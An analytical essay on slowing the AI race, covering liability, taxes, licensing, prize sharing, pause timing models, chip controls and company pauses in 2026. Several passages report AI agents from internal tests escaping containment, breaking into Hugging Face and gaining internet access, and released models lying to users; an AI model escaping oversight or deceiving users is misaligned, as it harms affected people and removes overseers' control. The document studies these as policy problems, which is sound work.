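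American law on AI liability was unsettled in 2026. Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have few precedents for deciding how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the customer who deploys its model. A company has a weak reason to change its plans if it can't tell whether it will ever have to pay damages.

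Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on liability and independent testing for the new Congress (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

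### Taxes and licences

The effect of a tax depends on what companies can deduct. If a government took half the prize but refunded half of every team's costs, a prize of 100 and a cost of 10 would become 50 and 5, and ten teams would still enter. Ordinary taxes on profits have some of this weakness, because companies can usually deduct what they spend on research. A tax meant to discourage builders would have to fall on revenue or compute.

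A compute tax makes it more expensive to enter the field and to develop AI quickly, since a company that wants to finish sooner has to run more chips. The tax could apply only to very large training runs, to spare ordinary users. It would give companies a stronger reason to find methods that need less compute, and those methods would eventually make it cheaper for others to build AI systems. If only one country taxed compute, data centres might also move abroad. Export controls on chips raise the cost of entry too, but only for foreign developers.

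Licensing lets a government choose directly who builds AI systems. In the earlier example of nine careful developers and a careless tenth, refusing a licence to the careless one would cut the risk from 27% to 9%, which no uniform tax could do. But the government would have to recognise the careless developer, and established companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

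Licence conditions that only demand more safety work may lead companies to speed up. In Gan's model, three racing companies spend 5% of their compute on safety and 50% on research into stronger systems. If a rule makes them all spend 25% on safety, they raise their research share to 75%, using compute that had gone to serving customers. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The risk would be 4% if they kept the same safety share but set the research share to suit the industry as a whole. A licence would therefore need to limit speed as well as require precautions.

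The US government was still debating such powers in autumn 2026. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A draft bill by Anthropic would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

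On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It is voluntary and has no penalties, and Gan points out that it leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes.

Under California's SB 53, a developer can already face penalties for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to commit to less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes this problem at OpenAI, which published a separate, narrower framework in May to comply with the law. In its main framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, but the narrower one leaves that promise out.

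None of these measures does much to restrain a state project, because a government that wants superintelligence for its armed forces can exempt itself from a tax or grant itself a licence.

### Sharing the prize

A company has less reason to take risks for profits it must share. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial share of the world economy. The promise costs a company little at the time, because it probably won't earn that much.

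The stag-hunt model shows why sharing could work where fear does not, if losing the race now costs nothing in itself. A company that launches first can still expect (1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D*, where *W* is the value of winning, *p* the chance of catastrophe and *D* the loss from one. If its rival launches first with an equally dangerous system, it can expect −*p* × *D*. The advantage of going first is the difference between these amounts:

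(1 − *p*) × *W*

If a company is sure its rival will launch, the loss *D* no longer affects its own decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that sharing a large enough percentage of the prize removes the problem. *D* would also affect the companies' decisions again if each trusted the other to wait.

A payment from the winner reduces the advantage of going first more if it goes to the loser than if it goes to outsiders. If the winner gives the loser a share *S*, the advantage falls to (1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*S*) × *W*. A 30% share cuts it by 60%, and an equal split removes it. Giving the 30% to outsiders cuts it by only 30%.

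The order is reversed for the number of builders, which falls only if some of the prize leaves the industry. In the entry model, giving 30% of the prize to outsiders leaves room for seven teams instead of ten. Giving it to the losing teams leaves room for all ten, since each can still expect a tenth of the total. Sharing the prize among builders therefore reduces only their haste.

Gan's model allows a rough comparison between sharing and liability. In it, companies hurry for two main reasons. Each wants the prize for coming first, and with three companies each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. Removing these motives has the following effects:

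| What changes | Compute spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| The winner's prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half | 8.4% | 49% |
| Each company counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| All companies adopt the pace that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 6% |

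Perfect liability would resemble the third row, and complete sharing of the prize would resemble the fourth, where the prize doesn't depend on speed. Sharing looks much better here, but that depends on how dangerous the race is. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the risk is about 8% with perfect liability and 10% with complete sharing. Every row has three companies, so all of the improvement comes from going more slowly. The improvement also depends on Gan's assumption that safety research steadily turns extra time into lower risk.

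Developers may abandon promises to share their profits once large profits look likely. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, the closest any frontier developer had come in practice to a Windfall Clause, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its non-profit parent received shares now worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. That is a lot of money for charity, but investors' possible gains are no longer capped, so the incentive to pursue an enormous success is stronger than before. A promise written into law or into a contract with rivals would be harder to drop.

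### Paying others not to build

Governments or companies could also reward teams for not building. In the entry model, a team guaranteed *g* for staying out will enter only if it expects to gain more than *g* by building. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10, a reward of 10 leaves five builders, the same number as a 50% tax.

The winner could pay for this. Suppose ten teams could build, and the winner gives 25% of the prize to the teams that didn't. Five teams build, and each can expect 75/5 − 10, or 5. The other five share 25, so they also get 5 each, and no team gains by switching. A 25% levy achieves as much as a 50% tax because it rewards abstaining as well as making building less attractive.

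It is hard to decide who deserves payment. If ten other groups also say they could have built a system, the payer has to split the same money among many more groups. Each then gets less than 2, and six teams build instead of five. The scheme would work best if the payer could tell who was really able to compete, for example because few groups owned enough compute.

The reward could also be access to existing systems. A country that can use the best AI on good terms has less need to build its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar offer of civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also argued for sharing AGI broadly, as the only remedy for a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things (Euronews, 2026). Unlike the treaty, his proposal requires no promise in return, so people could accept access and still build their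 own systems.

A country that accepts the bargain becomes dependent on whoever runs the system. The provider could raise the price or cut off access years later, after the country had lost the ability to build its own. Letting customers hold copies of somewhat weaker models, which the provider couldn't switch off, would reduce this dependence, but it would also give them a head start if they decided to build after all. Access works better as a substitute for commercial projects than for military ones, because an army will not want to rely on a system that a rival controls.

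### Joint projects and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Merging projects reduces the number of builders, and members of one team have nothing to gain by beating each other. OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 charter, which commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

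It is not entirely clear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave it out, and Euronews reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August, and the company's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) obliges it to publish the charter. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the promise and to explain what it had done to prepare. There is no public sign that OpenAI has a plan to carry it out.

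Even a sincere promise of this sort would be hard to apply. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and takes safety seriously. It would also have to know how close the rival is to success, and companies have good reasons to hide this. If two companies made the same promise but each thought the other careless, neither promise would take effect. An outside judge and a measurable trigger would make the promise more credible, and so would a contract that rewarded the company for stepping aside.

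Governments could merge projects across borders. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a draft treaty for such a project. A Forethought podcast discusses the "Intelsat model", named after the international consortium that ran communications satellites. Under this model, AGI would be treated as commercial infrastructure run by a coalition led by the United States, rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment. Members would get a share in the system and votes on how to run it, so they would have less reason to start their own, though countries left outside might have more reason to do so.

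### Fewer builders and more concentrated power

Measures that remove builders leave more power with those who remain. A tax or licence fee tends to drive out the weakest teams, who may not be the most careless. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which only one project is left outside China. The essay tentatively concludes that this would be bad because it would give so few people so much power, but it describes the question as very unclear.

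The worst outcome would be a small group seizing permanent control. Rival companies have the expertise to notice wrongdoing at a competitor and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to the public or lose customers. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would probably work very closely with the US government, so the two would be less able to check each other. Its leaders might even make the systems secretly loyal to a few people, and there would be few outside experts to find out.

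A well-designed project could reduce these dangers, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company in a competitive market has to serve its customers or fail, whereas a monopoly follows a rule only until someone with enough power changes it.

The benefits of merging are also uncertain. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but teams inside it could still compete, and regulation might make the race less intense without a merger. Pooling American compute could lengthen the lead over China and so allow more caution near the end. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had created a project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

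Having a single project also has mixed effects on security. It leaves fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it attracts more serious attacks. A critic in the online discussion of Forethought's essay thinks one project would still be safer. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project and a 33% chance at each of three smaller ones, they have a 70% chance of stealing at least one of the three.

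If a lone project's leaders are careless, or wrong about how to align AI, there is also nobody else to show them a better way. One of the essay's authors argued in the discussion that one good project could save the rest by sharing a reliable method of alignment, proving that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or showing that careful development can be profitable. The critic gave these a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk if they happened, but doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets.

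The same author would prefer five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40% chance of having solved it. Which is better depends on how the systems interact. If the first superintelligence decides everything and all five projects are equally fast, the chance of a good outcome is 40% either way. Five projects are better if two aligned systems can protect people from three misaligned ones, but a single project is better if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

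When the two later returned to the subject, companies had released models that lied to their users, and many people used them anyway, so both had become less confident that customers would reward safety. The author still thought two projects were better than one, but that two were probably better than six. The objection about power is therefore strongest against the last step to a monopoly, and much weaker against a tax or licence that reduces ten builders to five.

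Another commenter thought a merger would mainly slow progress, and gave fusion research as an example. In his account, funding went almost entirely to one reactor design for decades, and better designs may have gone unexplored. Someone else replied that fusion had been waiting for better materials and electronics. A slow monopoly would appeal to anyone who wants more time to make AI safe, but its power would be just as concentrated in the end.

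### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shrink the prize, because a company can't charge much for its system if a rival gives away one that is nearly as good. They also lower the cost of entry, because newcomers can start from the free model instead of training their own. If the prize falls from 100 to 50 and the cost from 10 to 5, ten teams still enter, but if the cost falls to 2, twenty-five do. Most of the additional teams would adapt existing models instead of advancing the frontier, so they would add more to the risk of misuse than to the risk that somebody loses control of a superintelligence.

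In theory, openness could reduce haste a great deal. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately, so none can get ahead. Because each company's research moves all of them forward together, each company weighs the full hazard it creates against the full benefit of arriving sooner. The companies slow to the pace in the last row of the table above, without any agreement about speed.

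Real releases are far from this ideal. They often come months after a company finishes a model, which leaves a lead worth racing for. Trained parameters also reveal only part of how the company made the model, and foreign rivals can use whatever it publishes. An open release may therefore do little to reduce the leaders' incentive to race, while helping others catch up.

The measures differ in what they do to the number of builders and their haste, and in how well they survive the release of capable open-weight models:

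| Measure | Number of builders | Haste | With open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Falls if the expected cost is high enough | Falls | People who misuse a copy may be impossible to find or unable to pay |
| Tax on the prize | Falls if builders are near breaking even | Falls | Misses people who use models without selling anything |
| Tax on compute | Falls if builders are near breaking even | Falls | Misses people who adapt a model cheaply |
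| Licensing | Falls directly | Falls only if the licence limits speed | Cannot recall models already released |
| Sharing the prize among builders | Does not fall | Falls | Matters less, because there is less to win |
| Rewards for not building | Falls | Falls if the winner pays for them | Free access removes the reason to promise anything |
| Joint projects | Falls directly | Falls between members, may rise between members and outsiders | Outsiders have a better starting point |

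Most of these measures depend on timing. A government can refuse to license a model, or can offer access to it in exchange for a promise, only while somebody still controls who has the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the parameters, the government has lost most of its influence over that model, though it can still influence who builds the next system.

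## What slowing down buys, and how far one party can do it alone

Taxes, liability and profit-sharing would mostly slow developers down. Delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if developers learn something useful in the extra time, and the systems they have already built can still fail in the meantime.

### When delay lowers the risk

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides the danger into two parts, much like the state and transition risks described earlier. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with every gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The total hazard per month is

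(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly state hazard and *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, both before safety research has reduced them. The speed of progress is *v*, and the stock of safety knowledge is *S*. During a pause *v* is zero, so only the state hazard remains, and it shrinks as *S* grows. After the pause, every further step is less dangerous than it would have been without the pause.

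Gan applies this to the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability gain, which takes place in the last three months. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be (a factor of e^(−1.03)).

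Without a pause, the hazard adds up to 1.39, which gives the 75% chance of catastrophe. A twelve-month pause at the very start reduces that hazard to 0.49 but adds about 0.02 for the extra year with the first system in use. The total of 0.51 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The figure of 36% is derived from a guess, so it can't confirm that the guess is right. The AI Futures Project had guessed that a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated the regime as a one-year pause and chose the rate of learning that produces 40%. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

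The formula is more useful for thinking about when to pause. If chip progress also stops, a pause lowers the risk as long as the current monthly state hazard, divided by the monthly rate of learning (0.086), is less than the hazard still to come. At the start of Gan's scenario, the quotient is 0.03 and the remaining hazard is 1.39, so pausing helps a great deal. The two are equal after about 16 months, and from then on a pause raises the risk. A year's pause starting one month before the end of the scenario would raise the remaining chance of catastrophe from 48% to 80%, because people would spend that year with an extremely capable system they didn't yet know how to control. This assumes that they keep using it, so late in development, switching a system off could matter more than halting the training of the next one.

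The benefit also depends on what developers do during the pause. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no compute of its own, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. A year with no compute for safety would leave 60% of the later danger, while a year with the usual 5% share would leave 36%. If a developer also moved all the compute it normally uses for capability research into safety, 11% would remain.

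### What developers would do with the time

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because he saw no good use for the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two things changed his mind in 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He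 believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. It would also give the public longer to decide how to use the technology.

In Gan's terms, Amodei thinks the rate of learning was too low in 2023. If the weak models of the time had made safety research a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the six months that the pause letter asked for would have reduced the later danger by 12% instead of 40%. This is a fair argument against pausing to do technical research, but it is less convincing against the letter's other aims, since nobody needs a powerful model to write shared safety protocols or train auditors. Amodei's own plan begins with outside evaluators inside the companies, which could have started admitting them in 2023.

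### Three objections to slowing down

Chips keep accumulating during a pause in training, so development may restart with a jump. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause, and the speed of research doubles every year. Development that would have taken 18 months takes 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. A one-year pause therefore delays the end of that period by only about five months.

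This weakens the case for a pause considerably. Developers reach the last and most dangerous steps with five extra months of safety research instead of twelve. At the usual rate of learning, each of those steps is 64% as dangerous as it would have been without the pause, compared with 36% if chips had not improved. Gan's model may even overstate the benefit of pausing, since a given step in it is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a day. People who worry about an abrupt restart think a sudden step is more dangerous, because nobody has time to notice what is going wrong.

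One answer is to use the idle chips for safety research. If a developer switched its whole capability-research share of chips to safety research during the year's pause, the last steps would be about 19% as dangerous as without a pause. A government could also limit how fast development restarts, or limit chips as well as training. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them. Gan leaves this possibility out but mentions that slowing down can change what companies invest.

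Another objection is that slowing down lets whoever is least careful take the lead. A rule that covers only companies that say they are building human-level AI would bind the ones with safety teams and miss a company that calls its models just tools. Even a well-written rule would not bind developers in other countries. How serious this problem is depends on how far ahead the careful developers are.

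The third objection, a general version of Amodei's point about 2023, is that safety research needs strong models to study, so holding back capabilities also holds back safety. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, so the best time to pause in Gan's model is at the start. If researchers learn more from stronger models, the best time is later, but still before the systems are too dangerous to keep running. The objection is a reason to time a pause carefully, or to go slowly throughout, and it weakens as models improve.

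### How long a leader can stop

A leader that stops doesn't lose its lead at once. In Gan's model a follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, for instance from publications. Its own research moves it forward by a certain amount each month. The leader's ideas close a fixed share of the remaining gap, so they help less and less as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, the gap is *G* and the leader's ideas close a share *δ* of it each month, the follower draws level after

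*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δ* × *G*/*a*)

Suppose the leader stops when the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. If the follower relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in six months. If 80% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, it needs twice as long, because it runs out of those ideas before it catches up. In Gan's full calibration, where research speeds up over time, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader at first, and the follower needs 12 months.

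The 81% was not measured either. Gan took the six months and the twelve months from the AI Futures Project, which had proposed a lead of four to eight months, and calculated how much copying would make the two figures consistent. A four-month lead would give 94%, and an eight-month lead would give 58%. If followers depend less on the leader's ideas, a leader has less time than Gan's example suggests.

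A leader that only slows down can keep its position for longer. It stays ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own, which in the calibration takes 0.86% of its compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But the gap shrinks almost to nothing, leaving the leader no time to react to a surprise. If the leader puts 0.5% of its compute into research and 25% into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

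### When limits at home raise the risk abroad

The follower is also a source of danger. Gan assumes that the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate and never slows down. If both countries race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80%. The table gives this chance for several kinds of restraint by the leader alone, first assuming that all danger ends when one country completes the period, then assuming that the other country also continues to the end.

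| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Goes slowly throughout, with 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its own monthly hazard under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
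| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |

Two of these policies raise the global risk even though they make the leader safer. Without the follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. But both slow the leader mainly towards the end, when its systems are most capable. The follower then catches up, so there are two highly dangerous programmes instead of one. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

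A country that wants to restrain its own companies should therefore do so early or evenly, and make sure they spend the time on safety. The difference between 29% and 71% comes entirely from how the leader uses its compute during the same twelve months. The best time to pause also depends on how long the whole period lasts. If it lasted 36 months instead of 18, a lone leader would do best to start its pause in month 15, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 49%.

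The risks in the right-hand column are much higher. That column applies unless the first country to finish can protect everyone from the second, perhaps with its own AI. Without such protection, a pause by the leader does little by itself, because the follower still builds dangerous systems. Sharing safety methods helps far more. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the 94% risk after a year's pause would fall to 47%. This supports publishing safety research even when rivals can use it, provided that it doesn't also help them build stronger systems.

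### Leads in late 2026, and what chip controls do to them

The best available measurements compare open-weight models with the closed ones that companies sell. Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in mid-October, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

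If the lead is three months, and followers get 80% of their progress from the leader as in Gan's example, American developers could stop for about six months before the makers of Kimi caught up. If followers copy less, that could fall to three months. If the cybersecurity figure is right instead, American developers could stop for about a year. These are rough estimates, and the true lead is probably longer, because American companies have more capable models than the ones they sell. A single company has less time than the country, because its closest rivals are other American companies.

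Governments can try to lengthen the lead with export controls on chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* partly credits them for America's advantage in compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this view, though the controls also seem to hurt Chinese companies. Those companies had been getting around the controls by using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times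 (2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Chip controls buy less time in Gan's model than one might expect. Three ways of holding back the follower would have these effects, if the leader paused for as long as it could without losing its lead:

| What changes for the follower | Months to catch up | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 29% |
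| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| It picks up the leader's ideas half as fast | 14.9 | 18% |

The table compares a halving of the flow of ideas with a much smaller cut in the follower's own research, which makes secrecy look more effective than chip controls. By Gan's simpler formula for constant speeds, the leader gets about 16 months instead of 12 whether the flow of ideas is halved or a chip shortage halves the speed of the follower's own research. A 10% cut in either one gives the leader about 0.6 months more.

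A longer lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. In the last row of the table, more than half of the reduction in risk from 29% to 18% comes from the leader pausing for longer than 12 months. Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls while it pursues coordination with China on safety, which fits this reasoning. But a government that uses the controls to win the race faster gets much less safety from them. The controls may also affect the chances of an agreement, because a follower with fewer chips poses less of a threat to a leader that has promised to wait.

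### What companies have done alone

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributes the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

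OpenAI used the time mostly for security and monitoring. It isolated model-written programs from the internet and other internal networks, and set up automated monitors to look for unauthorized access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they must pause the activity that triggered it. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and OpenAI acknowledged high costs and delays to its research. Many Astra runs stayed paused until engineers could move them to the new environment, starting with safety work.

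About a month later, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements made after the first incident had proved insufficient. The company paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The second escape suggests that the first pause, of two weeks, was too short, or that engineers spent it on the wrong weaknesses. Either way, a pause of fixed length gives little assurance unless somebody tests the result before work resumes.

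OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but it admits that AI is hard to analyse so rigorously. In October, it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment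 after release.

Anthropic's written policy moved in the opposite direction. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own, arguing, as described earlier, that a lone pause could leave the frontier to less careful companies. Gan's model gives this some support, since a pause that lasts as long as necessary could outlast a lead of a few months. It gives less support to dropping a promise of a short pause, since a leader could pause briefly and still be ahead.

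Anthropic has since held back anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model in January instead of November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wants at least six more weeks to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the frontier to areas such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

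Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This resembles the rule about older models in Gan's table, which backfired because it let the follower catch up at the end. Two weeks is probably too short to help a follower much, but it is also too short to improve safety much.

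All these pauses are short compared with the leads. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, six weeks of safety research reduces later danger by about 11%, and two weeks by 4%. A company that fixes a known security hole may do better than that average. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and there is no reason to doubt it. Still, both companies showed that a frontier developer can stop part of its work for weeks and remain at the frontier. Because each chose its own dates and terms, rivals and the public can't count on either to pause again, or to pause for longer when the danger is greater.

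### Keeping models inside the company

A developer can also choose not to release a finished model. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

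Withholding a model clearly reduces misuse, since outsiders can't use it to help make a weapon unless they steal it. Withholding may also slow developers who are behind by giving them less to learn from, but it makes the leader's advantage harder for anyone else to judge.

Withholding a model from release does much less to prevent loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems came from tests inside OpenAI, so not releasing them did not prevent the break-in. Anthropic likewise told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that withholds a model but uses it to build the next one also keeps up the pace of development, while outside researchers and customers lose the chance to find the model's faults.

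## Why companies find it hard to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to rivals within months. If all the leading companies slowed down at once, none would lose ground to the others. In the second half of 2026, the heads of four of these companies endorsed this idea, but acting on it proved much harder.

Their staff took the first step in July, when 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei himself and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and that nobody yet has the tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. If the AI race is a stag hunt, such common knowledge could help sustain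 restraint.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

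Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its rivals responded quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon after noon, and that evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

### What counts as slowing down

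None of the four specified a speed. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast and that training would not stop, which is compatible with almost any pace. A company's promise to go more slowly than it otherwise would is also nearly impossible to check, because nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without the promise.

By early December there were at least four proposals for what to limit:

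- the compute that companies spend on AI research
- how soon a company may use a new model to help build the next one
- the capabilities a model may have before safety and security measures catch up
- how far AI may surpass human intelligence

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested the last of these in an essay on 30 November, with a limit that would change over time. Amodei favours the second and third. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers the first (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

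Compute is the easiest thing to measure, since outsiders can count chips and inspect records of their use. But a fixed limit becomes looser as methods improve. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given advance, the same limit allows twice as many advances. A capability threshold avoids this problem but requires somebody to judge whether safety has kept up, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable with the current science.

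A waiting period is simple to state, but it applies only to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. A company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, unless the rule added the steps together. A limit on intelligence would need an agreed scale for superhuman abilities, and it would not restrain a company still below it.

The companies could therefore all support pacing in September without agreeing on anything that would change their plans. They would also disagree about which measure is fair. For example, a company with fewer chips but better methods would prefer a limit on compute, while one with plenty of chips might prefer a waiting period.

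### Trust and embedded evaluators

Even a precise agreement fails if one company secretly breaks it. As with a ban, this becomes more likely as more companies join. Companies are also less likely to keep their promises if they suspect that another is cheating.

Amodei proposes to address this problem with embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check the company's safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished products and how it trains its models. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

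People with this kind of access can check whether a large training run has begun, whether the monitoring software is switched on, or whether researchers used a new model before its waiting period ended. They can't establish that a model is safe if the company's own experts don't know how to. They may also miss a project that the company hides, and they learn nothing about companies that haven't let them in.

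Detection deters cheating only if getting caught is costly. Suppose a company gains *G* by secretly breaking an agreement and loses *L* if somebody finds out. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is greater than

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

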